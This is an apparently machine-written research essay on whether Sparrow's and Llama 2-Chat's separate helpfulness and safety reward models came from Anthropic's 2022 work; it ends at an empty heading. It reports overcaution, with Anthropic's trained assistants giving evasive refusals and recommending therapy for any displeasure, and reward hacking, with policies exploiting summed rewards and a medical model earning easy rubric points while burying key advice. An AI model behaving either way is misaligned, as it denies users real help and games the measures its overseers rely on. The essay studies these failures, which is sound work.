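# Separate helpfulness and safety reward models at DeepMind and Meta, 2022 to 2023: Anthropic's influence or independent invention?

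## What is a reward model, and what would show that one laboratory took an idea from another?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well under a reward model, which is a model of human judgements. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In 2022 DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained a dialogue agent called Sparrow with one kind of reward model for what people prefer and another for whether the agent had broken a rule. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained Llama 2-Chat with one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. Anthropic had reported in April 2022 that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in training, but it kept a single reward model (which it called a "preference model"). Anthropic's report may have influenced the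 two later designs, or DeepMind and Meta may have arrived at them under the same engineering pressures.

### From human choices to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. Developers give it a prompt, sample two or more answers and ask a human rater which is best. The record of that choice is called a preference comparison. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people can reliably pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

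The next step is to fit the reward model to these choices. Developers generally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater really made:

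loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a rater chose A, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over a large set of comparisons, and comparisons the model ordered wrongly have a stronger effect on the weights.

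The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, which doesn't matter when there is only one reward model.

In the last step, the language model that writes the answers, now called the policy, responds to new prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They used such a penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer, and they repeatedly collected new ratings of the improved policy's answers and trained again. Reranking is a simpler use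 of a reward model that doesn't change the policy. The system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes extra computation every time someone uses the system, whereas reinforcement learning takes extra computation only during training.

A reward model can also be trained on yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. A rater might label whether a dialogue broke a given rule, and a classifier trained on those labels outputs a probability that can serve as a reward.

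### One score or several

A single reward model has to combine many things into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture. In such a model, no one explicitly sets the balance between helpfulness and safety; it depends on which comparisons went into the training set, in what proportions, and which responses the raters chose.

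The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each goal on its own data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared these approaches in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons and one on both. All three started from the same pretrained network and used the same pairwise loss, so only the data differed.

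Separate reward models postpone the trade-off between helpfulness and safety without removing it, because the usual algorithms for training a policy need one number per answer. Developers commonly add the scores using fixed weights, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that very different answers can then get the same total. With three equally weighted rewards, the profiles [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] tie, so in mathematics training a correct but badly formatted answer can earn as much as a well-formatted wrong one. For a chat assistant, a safe but useless refusal could tie with a useful but dangerous reply. Adding the scores also makes their arbitrary zero points and differing ranges matter, so developers often rescale each score first.

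The formula for combining scores is as much a part of a design as the number of reward models, and some formulas treat helpfulness and safety less evenly than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a constrained version, in which the reward is the helpfulness score minus λ · max(0, τ − safety score). An answer whose safety score is above the threshold τ receives no penalty. Below the threshold, a large λ makes the penalty outweigh any gain in helpfulness. The guide's strictest option trains the model for helpfulness only after it meets a safety condition. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes transforming each score before adding them, so that the sum corresponds to a logical AND and an answer does well only if it is good on every property.

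*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats separate reward models for helpfulness and safety as standard, giving them as the answer to a practice question. That doesn't show the design was obvious in 2022, when Anthropic faced the same problem and chose a different design.

### The order of events

| Date | Developer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic | First assistant paper, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" as the aims |
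| January 2022 | Google | LaMDA, a dialogue system whose raters labelled answers against individual safety objectives |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Second assistant paper, with RLHF, the helpfulness–harmlessness tension and the public HH data |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, with separate preference and rule reward models |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2-Chat, with separate helpfulness and safety reward models |

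The HH data are Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), which announced Sparrow, is dated 22 September, about five months after Anthropic's second paper. Meta had fifteen months to read Anthropic's paper, and for the last ten it could also read about Sparrow. Any account of where Meta's design came from therefore has to allow for possible influence from DeepMind as well as Anthropic.

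### Influence, parallel invention and common ancestry

Anthropic influenced Sparrow or Llama 2-Chat if, without Anthropic's work, the later design would have been different or would have come later. Parallel invention means that two groups reach a similar design without either depending on the other. Common ancestry means that two groups' designs are similar because both groups learned from the same earlier work or people. DeepMind and Meta have some common ancestry, since both drew on OpenAI's earlier research on learning from comparisons, DeepMind for its cycle of rating and retraining and Meta for its ranking loss.

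The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that two or more scientists make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He wrote that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". In 1961 he had made a stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining.

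Later counts do not support so strong a view, at least for ordinary work. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project, which Clancy converts to a risk of roughly 2.5% over a project's life. A study of structural biology, where a central databank registers finished protein models before publication, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. The rate seems to be higher for ideas that people can recognise in advance as important, since many more teams competed over the proteins most likely to attract citations.

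That last finding favours parallel invention here. Any company preparing a chatbot for the public could see that it had to be both useful and safe, and training a second reward model is a small step for a team that already trains one. The numbers apply poorly to this case, though, because they concern whole papers rather than one component of a large system. They also concern teams that didn't know of each other's results, while the DeepMind and Meta teams had both read and cited Anthropic's April 2022 paper. Clancy also describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists on the two sides began to study increasingly different topics, so some of the similarity between research groups evidently depends on access to each other's work.

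Whether two laboratories had the same idea also depends on how broadly the idea is defined. Michaël Bikard, who calls simultaneous discoveries "idea twins", writes in INSEAD Knowledge that a list of 148 of them published in 1922 was heavily criticized for being vague about this. Sparrow and Llama 2-Chat are twins if the idea is to use more than one reward model, but they look less alike if it is to check each dialogue against a list of written rules, which only Sparrow's builders did.

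It therefore helps to distinguish three things that one laboratory can take from another. The first is the diagnosis of a problem, here that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The second is the vocabulary and data for describing and studying it, such as the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" or the HH data. The third is the design that addresses it. Anthropic's April 2022 paper offered a diagnosis, a vocabulary and a dataset, but it used a single reward model, so nobody could have copied a two-model design from it. It could still have given other teams a reason to build one, which would count as influence.

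### What each kind of evidence can prove

The most direct evidence is what the builders themselves say. Glaese and colleagues write that they "borrow" the helpful, honest and harmless scheme from Anthropic's 2021 paper, replacing "honest" with "correct", so we know where the wording came from. A stated reason for a design is also good evidence, but weaker, because authors write their explanations after the work and may cite a published finding to justify what they would have done anyway.

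Reused data prove that material moved from one group to another and fix the earliest date it could have been used, but they prove little about whether the design was taken too. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the HH data still had over 28,000 downloads a month in October 2026 and that developers had trained more than 501 public reward models on them. The same files can train one reward model or two, as their own experiment did. The files come divided into helpfulness and harmlessness parts, which makes it easy to try separate models, but users can also combine the parts.

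Dates can rule out influence but can't establish it. A team that had settled its design before April 2022 did not get it from a paper published that month, although it may have learned of the idea earlier through conversations or unpublished drafts. Publication dates are also a poor guide to when people made decisions. Sparrow's builders repeatedly collected ratings and retrained the model before announcing it in September 2022, so they must have made some of their choices well before then.

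A company's earlier practice is the most direct evidence of whether it would have reached the design without Anthropic. If it was already scoring safety separately from quality before Anthropic published, it could have developed the later design from its own work. This weakens the case for influence on the design, though an outside finding might still have persuaded the team to keep or extend that practice.

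Similarities between two systems are stronger evidence of copying the more arbitrary they are. Two teams working on the same problem will tend to share the features it requires, and a separate safety score may be one of these. A shared mistake, unusual constant or odd label would be much harder to explain without copying.

Citations are another kind of evidence, easy to find but also easy to overinterpret. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers who had published papers in 2015, asking how much particular references had influenced their research choices. The lowest rating meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. Respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having minor or very minor influence. They had discovered about 42% midway through the project or later, after making many of the key choices. The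 estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6% for a work with one citation to about 21% for a work with 10,000. The survey covered academic fields in general and relied on researchers' memories, so the percentages may not fit reports from AI companies. Still, given these results, a citation alone, even of a famous paper, could reflect anything from decisive influence to courtesy. Researchers also cite work to distinguish their own from it. Glaese and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's April 2022 paper partly to note that it used a single reward model.

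A missing citation doesn't prove independence either. When The Scientist surveyed its readers about missing citations, one respondent thought that citing the original paper could waste the time of a reader who wants a recent summary. Researchers may also forget where they met an idea, or pick it up from a colleague who never named the source. A missing citation is the strongest evidence of independence when the authors discuss closely related work in detail and had no evident reason to leave the earlier paper out.

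## What had Anthropic reported about helpfulness and harmlessness?

In December 2021 Anthropic published its first paper on a general-purpose assistant, which it wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Four months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with RLHF and measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They knew of no earlier work that had explicitly studied this tension.

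### Helpful, honest and harmless

Bai and colleagues didn't strictly define "helpful", "honest" or "harmless" for Anthropic's raters. They mostly let the raters interpret the words as they saw fit, but the written instructions show roughly what the researchers had in mind. A helpful assistant makes a thoughtful attempt at the task, as a friend or an expert would. An honest one doesn't invent facts, statistics or websites, or pretend to be a person who can look something up. A harmless one doesn't use toxic language or help with plans such as robbing a bank.

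Helpfulness and harmlessness already limited each other in Anthropic's own materials. Anthropic told raters judging helpfulness that the assistant should politely refuse a highly inappropriate request, so a refusal could be the better answer even when they were judging helpfulness. Conversely, Anthropic prompted its models with a text describing an assistant that "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful".

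Bai and colleagues did not collect a separate dataset for honesty, because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach it better. They told raters that lying isn't helpful and otherwise treated honesty as part of helpfulness. This left honesty in conflict with other parts of helpfulness within the same data. On a set of test questions from the 2021 paper, their reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, but its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, on a question about US presidential elections, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation with subtle errors to an answer that admitted not knowing.

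Anthropic thus began with three goals and collected data for two. Meta later used a similar two-way division, into helpfulness and safety.

### Two collections of comparisons

The raters were crowdworkers whom Anthropic hired through the online platforms MTurk and Upwork. They held written conversations with a language model. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there.

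For the helpfulness data, raters asked the model for help with any task that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model say something harmful, which Anthropic calls red-teaming, and chose the *more harmful* of its two replies. The other reply counted as the better one in training.

Because each conversation continued from the chosen reply, helpfulness conversations tended to get better over time and harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues wanted raters to be able to fully exploit the model's weaknesses, which also suited their other work on harmful behaviour. Asking for the least harmful reply had also caused problems in early versions of the experiment, when some raters found it confusing to pick that reply while trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and often made errors.

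The team collected the comparisons in three batches, as its models improved:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Anthropic's starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Reranked | The starting model, with a reward model choosing among its answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

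Altogether, the data included about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Nearly all the harmlessness data came from conversations with the weakest of these models, so the reward model was trained on few examples of how a better assistant might handle a dangerous request.

The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The team selected its regular workers for the quality of their writing, not for how well their choices matched anyone else's.

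### One reward model for both goals

Bai and colleagues mixed the two collections and trained a single reward model on them at each of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each reward model started as an ordinary language model and was trained first on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the human comparisons.

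In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy received

total reward = r − 0.001 · D,

where r is the reward model's score for the answer and D measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. Neither goal has a term of its own in this formula. Besides the comparisons behind r, the balance between them depended on the mixture of prompts that the policy practised on.

A single reward model can still treat the two kinds of conversation differently. Bai and colleagues suggested that theirs might be learning to classify each conversation and then score the reply by the standard for that class, which would resemble what a developer does explicitly by using two reward models. They did not look inside the network to test this conjecture.

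Mixing the data had minor drawbacks, though none serious enough to justify separate models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness gave well-calibrated probabilities: when it gave an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 80% of the time. The mixed model was slightly under-confident. Accuracy also improved somewhat more regularly with model and dataset size when the team trained on only one kind of data.

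### The conflict inside the reward model

The clearest evidence of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. Bai and colleagues varied the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons so that no mixture had more data. They then tested every model on held-out comparisons of both kinds, counting how often it gave the better answer the higher score.

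A model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so one that scores well below half has learned something that leads it to the wrong choice. Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank, and one reply offers a plan while the other declines. A model that has learned only to favour replies that do what the user wants will choose the plan. A model that has learned only to avoid harm may make the reverse mistake on an ordinary question and choose a reply that avoids answering.

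The result shows a conflict between these two datasets, but it's harder to say how much of the conflict comes from the goals themselves. The datasets differed in what people requested, which direction the conversations took, and whether raters picked the better or worse reply. They also rarely contradict each other directly, because one is mostly ordinary requests and the other mostly attempts to cause trouble. A model that can distinguish the two can do well on both.

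Larger models seemed better at learning both helpfulness and harmlessness. When the training data contained some of each, the largest reward models kept most of their accuracy across a wide range of mixtures. The accuracy of smaller models depended more on the proportions and peaked more distinctly near an even mix.

Bai and colleagues checked this in another way, by keeping all the data and changing how much each kind counted:

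total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss.

Anthropic tried values of λ from 1 to 10. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on the two goals was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1, roughly as one would expect, since helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harmlessness comparisons by more than two to one in the data used for most of the experiments.

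The team also tested whether any two goals would conflict in this way. They mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of written summaries, and large reward models did as well on both tasks as models trained on each alone. So the conflict was fairly specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not come simply from training one model on several tasks.

The below-chance scores support building two reward models, because they show that one goal can't substitute for the other. But the results for larger models suggest that a single reward model handles both goals better as it grows, which weakens the case for adding a second.

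### Evasive answers after training

The conflict was more visible in the assistants themselves. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

To find out what had gone wrong, Anthropic's researchers followed a 52-billion-parameter policy through training and recorded its reward separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, its scores rose to the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while on helpfulness prompts they stayed well within that range. The policy had optimized too much for harmlessness and probably too little for helpfulness. The researchers could see this by sorting the prompts, without a second reward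 model, but the combined average could not have shown it.

The final assistant was still somewhat evasive. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it had no criteria for deciding and was just an AI assistant with no opinions on subjective matters. But it gave a fairly complete answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. By adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, the team could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them.

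The team also trained models for helpfulness alone and compared them with models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only models, but those models were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. The models trained for both goals were still very helpful.

In one comparison, however, the model trained for both goals did better than the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal exchanges between a person and an assistant, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with the models'. The crowdworkers preferred the model trained for both goals to the writers 56% of the time, and preferred the helpful-only model to the writers 51% of the time. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the writers' prompts, which differed from those in the usual conversations and were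 seldom adversarial. So at least the size of the penalty for harmlessness training, and perhaps its direction, depends on what people ask.

### Anthropic's explanation and remedies

Bai and colleagues blamed the evasiveness partly on how easy it is to refuse. To score well on a harmful prompt, a model only has to recognise the harm and reply with something like "I can't answer that." This takes much less skill than being helpful across thousands of tasks, so the model learns it sooner.

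They also blamed their own data. Raters in the harmlessness task always chose the worse reply, so the conversations moved away from good behaviour. The models learned what to avoid, but after the first turn they never saw a sophisticated response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". More data of the same kind would not have taught this, because there is little room to improve on a flat refusal if it is the least harmful reply available.

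Anthropic gave broadly the same explanation later that year in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which said that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs.

As an immediate remedy, Bai and colleagues gave the policy a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they said partly resolved the problem. As they trained their final assistant, they checked how often it assigned a higher probability to the better of two replies in held-out comparisons. But this did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was responsible.

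In the longer term, Anthropic planned to collect harmlessness data in which raters choose the best reply, and it recommended that other developers do the same. This would change the data but not the reward model. Anthropic still expected some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, with caution slightly reducing a model's performance.

### Did Anthropic consider separate reward models?

Bai and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to train a policy on separate rewards. They kept their helpfulness and harmlessness data separate and trained reward models on each alone. They used these models to study how reward models behave, and used the helpfulness-only ones to build and test assistants without harmlessness training. But they did not report scoring the same answer with both kinds of model and combining the scores, nor did they discuss and reject the idea.

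Anthropic's researchers did train pairs of reward models, but to test how easily a policy could exploit its reward. They split the comparisons into random halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other to check whether the apparent improvement was real. Both models scored the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the split was a precaution against overfitting and did not separate the two goals.

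The closest thing to a separate safety component was a filter for strange or harmful requests. The researchers recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed ordinary helpfulness prompts, then measured how far the activity for a new prompt was from that norm. They scored the filter by how often it rated a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version scored about 0.85 without any harmful examples and 0.94 with ten. The filter was applied to the user's request, not the assistant's answer, and it played no part in the reward.

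Anthropic's researchers also considered changing how the reward model's score was used. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to feed the raw score directly into training, except that earlier work had done so, and that it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily. With a single score, an answer could score low because it was dangerous or merely because it was useless, so a heavier penalty on low scores would fall on both. A separate safety score would let developers penalise only the dangerous answers, but the paper did not take that step.

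Anthropic's reasons for not adding a second reward model have to be inferred. Bai and colleagues described simplicity as essential because they thought that treating failures case by case would address only visible symptoms and create a false sense of security. They were also pleased that their method had fewer parts than comparable projects' methods. Their largest reward models seemed to handle both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they traced much of the evasiveness to the data, so they had little reason to add another model.

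*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes a model trained to predict both harmlessness and helpfulness, but calls it a "harmlessness preference model" as shorthand. The model ranked 16 candidate answers so that the system could show raters the two least harmful. Readers who took the name literally might have believed that Anthropic had already trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the phrase could conceivably have spread an idea that Anthropic had not put into practice.

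### What another laboratory could take from the paper

A reader at DeepMind in the spring of 2022 could have learned that training for harmlessness can make an assistant evasive, that a reward model trained on one goal fails badly on the other, and that asking raters to choose the worse reply adds to the problem. Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised the harmlessness comparisons for later. They wanted other laboratories to use both, and argued that companies should share such data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. Meta began work on Llama 2-Chat later and used the HH data.

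Anthropic's published advice was to collect better harmlessness data, adjust the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and use larger models. A team that followed this advice would have built an improved version of Anthropic's single reward model. To arrive at two reward models, the team would have had to treat the below-chance scores as a reason to keep the two judgements separate, or get the idea from somewhere else.

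## How did Sparrow use its rule and preference reward models?

Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind gave raters two separate tasks. In one, they picked the best of several answers. In the other, they tried to make the model break a written rule and then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained preference reward models on the first kind of judgement and a rule reward model on the second. They combined the scores only at the end, using one formula to choose among finished answers and another to train the policy.

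Sparrow started as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave Chinchilla a hand-written prompt showing an agent that behaved well in conversation, and used this prompted version as their baseline. With a second prompt, the model could also write a query for Google Search and base its answer on a passage from the results. The user saw that passage as evidence.

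### The 23 rules

The researchers wanted dialogue to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these goals into 23 short rules. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening". Another forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. Each rule had to make sense by itself, because raters would work on a different rule in each dialogue.

The baseline rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to base rules on. They took likely risks from published classifications of harm, consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice, and then looked for cases where the model broke the resulting rules. They chose the rules to test the method and warned that the list would need to be expanded substantially before real-world use.

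Sparrow's rules cover more than safety, so its rule reward model has a wider scope than the safety reward model Meta built later. Some rules require the agent to answer the user's question, stay on topic and avoid repeating itself, while others forbid it from claiming to have a body. The baseline frequently broke rules of these kinds. Refusing to answer a harmless question could break the rule about answering questions, so the rule score could penalize evasiveness as well as harm.

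### Two rating tasks

In the preference task, raters read an unfinished dialogue and chose the best way to continue it. When the researchers were teaching Sparrow to search, raters saw four options, two with evidence and two without. The chosen option became the next turn. The model wrote candidates for both the user's and the agent's turns, and raters chose among them. Raters also judged whether each answer was plausible and whether any evidence supported it.

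In adversarial probing, a rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether the model had followed it. To calculate how often models broke rules, the researchers dropped the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow".

Glaese and colleagues saw these tasks as serving the same purposes as Anthropic's two collections. But Anthropic's harmlessness data record only which of two replies was worse, and both might have been acceptable or both dangerous. Sparrow's raters judged each dialogue against a fixed standard, so they could identify a violation without comparing two replies.

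Probing for some rules exposed raters to upsetting material. The researchers monitored their well-being, limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics and let raters skip rules without penalty. As a result, some rules had less data than others.

### How the preference models scored an answer

A preference reward model gave each answer an Elo score, named after the rating system used in chess. It was trained so that these scores would predict which answer a rater would choose:

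P(rater chooses answer i) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₖ)),

where k is the number of answers and rᵢ is the score of answer i. If one answer scores 1 and three others score 0, the first has a 48% chance of being the rater's choice. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers added an answer from an unrelated comparison to each set to help the preference model learn to penalise off-topic replies. They also trained it to predict whether an answer's evidence was supportive and plausible. When raters marked every answer in a set as poor, training pushed all the scores below zero, which made the zero point less arbitrary than in an ordinary preference model.

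### How the rule model judged a dialogue

The rule reward model took a dialogue and the text of one rule, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule at any point in the dialogue. Glaese and colleagues trained it to output "Yes" or "No" to match the raters' labels.

One network could handle all 23 rules because the rule was part of its input. It could also reuse much of its computation on a dialogue from one rule to the next, so the total computation grew only slowly with the number of rules. In principle, developers could add a rule by writing a sentence and collecting some labels for it, without building another classifier.

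### Making several large models affordable

During reinforcement learning, the researchers used three reward models, two for preferences and one for rules. These ran alongside the policy, a value function to predict how much reward to expect, and a copy of the starting model to measure how far the policy had drifted from it.

Six separate networks of Chinchilla's size would have about 420 billion parameters in total. To save memory, the researchers froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so that training could not change them. All the networks shared a single copy of those layers and differed only in the last 16.

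If the parameters are spread evenly across the layers, the shared part has about 56 billion parameters and each set of top layers has about 14 billion. All six networks then need about 140 billion parameters, a third of the original total. Each extra reward model adds about 14 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Separate reward models therefore required far fewer additional resources, at least for a laboratory that could already train a policy of this size.

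### Choosing among finished answers

Sparrow's best version drew eight candidate answers for each reply. It wrote four without searching. For the others, it generated two search queries, retrieved two results for each and wrote an answer from each result. The reward models scored all eight, and the user saw the answer with the highest combined score:

score = σ(p − p̄) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

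Here p is the answer's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score on a set of validation examples, and fᵢ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 when p equals p̄. The second factor is the geometric mean of the fᵢ values, which is the nth root of their product.

An answer needs a reasonable score on both factors because they are multiplied, so a score close to zero on either one brings the total close to zero. Reranking also determined whether Sparrow showed evidence, since the same formula scored candidates with and without it.

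### Combining the scores during training

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues added the scores instead:

reward = normalised preference score + normalised average rule score + rewards for valid and concise answers.

The average rule score is the mean over all the rules. To normalise a score, the researchers subtracted its running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. Meta later used a different formula for Llama 2-Chat, which selected either the helpfulness score or the safety score, depending on the prompt and the safety score.

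The policy trained on questions from a public dataset, ordinary and adversarial conversations with people, and hostile questions written by another language model. It also continued its own conversations, writing both the user's and the agent's turns. The user turns received only the preference reward, because the rules applied only to the agent.

### How averaging can hide a violation

The effect of one violation depends on how many rules there are. For example, Sparrow might use the reranking formula to choose between two candidate answers. The first scores one point above average on preference but probably breaks one rule, with only a 0.20 probability of following that rule and a 0.95 probability of following each of the others. The second scores average on preference and has a 0.95 probability of following each rule.

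| Candidate answer | Preference factor | Rule factor with 2 rules | Total with 2 rules | Rule factor with 23 rules | Total with 23 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better liked, probably breaks one rule | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Average preference, probably follows all rules | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The compliant answer wins when there are two to four rules and loses when there are five to 23. With all 23, it would win only if the other answer's probability of following the broken rule fell below about 0.00015. The formula can still reject an answer for one violation, but only if the rule reward model assigns a near-zero probability that the answer follows the rule.

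Without the nth root, the compliant answer would score more than three times as high as the other, regardless of the number of rules. But small differences in probability would compound across rules. An answer with a 0.95 probability of complying with each of 23 rules would have a rule factor of 0.31, while one with 0.99 for each would have 0.79. Slight classifier errors could therefore outweigh a large difference in preference. The root reduces this problem, but it also reduces the penalty for a real violation.

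The training reward has a similar weakness. In the same example, the violation lowers the average rule score by 0.375 with two rules and by 0.033 with 23. Normalisation offsets part of this, because an average over many rules also tends to vary less. If violations of different rules were equally common and independent, one violation would count about 3.4 times less with 23 rules than with two, instead of 11.5 times less. Even a violation predicted with probability 1 would affect only one of the 23 scores in the average, so a high enough preference score could make up for it.

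The logarithm of the reranking formula makes it easier to compare with later proposals:

log score = log σ(p − p̄) + (1/n) × (log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ).

The first term has the same form as the transformation proposed in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which subtracts a reference score and takes the log-sigmoid. That paper illustrates the problem with adding raw scores. One answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but adding the transformed scores makes training favour the first answer by a factor of about 1.8. Sparrow's 2022 reranking formula had part of this protection, weakened by the 1/n, but its training reward had none.

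*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about sums, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports evidence for it in medical conversations. The 2026 study trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a reward that added up many separate criteria. The model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on other criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to earn easy points while omitting or burying the most important advice. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss.

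We can't tell from that experiment how much averaging harmed Sparrow, because the experiment's criteria mostly rewarded useful content, while many of Sparrow's rules prohibited something. The problem also varied by subject. In writing and general dialogue, two AI judges that compared answers without seeing the criteria preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

A stricter formula could have given the rules more influence without changing the reward models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Another option is to adjust the combined reward so that it ranks answers correctly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI generated better and worse answers to the same prompts, then adjusted the weights on their rule-based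 features so that the better answers ranked higher. They identified Sparrow as the work most closely related to their own method, but noted that its developers had not fitted the combined reward this way.

### What the rule reward added

To separate the effects of the two rewards, Glaese and colleagues trained several policies from Chinchilla and tested them without search or reranking. The policy trained only on preference rewards produced answers that raters liked much more than the baseline's, but it also broke rules more often.

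Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations, written by people and by another language model, to the policy's training. The policy trained with both changes broke the fewest rules, and raters still substantially preferred it to the baseline. The researchers wrote that the tension between preference and rule-following was in line with Anthropic's finding.

The comparison is good evidence that preference judgements alone were not enough. Raters sometimes preferred answers that broke a rule, and the policy learned to produce more of them. But none of these policies used a single reward model trained on both preferences and rule labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate models were better than a combined one. Adversarial conversations also helped, which suggests that part of the problem was the data the policy had trained on. Anthropic had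 made a similar change when it adjusted its mixture of prompts.

### How well Sparrow followed the rules

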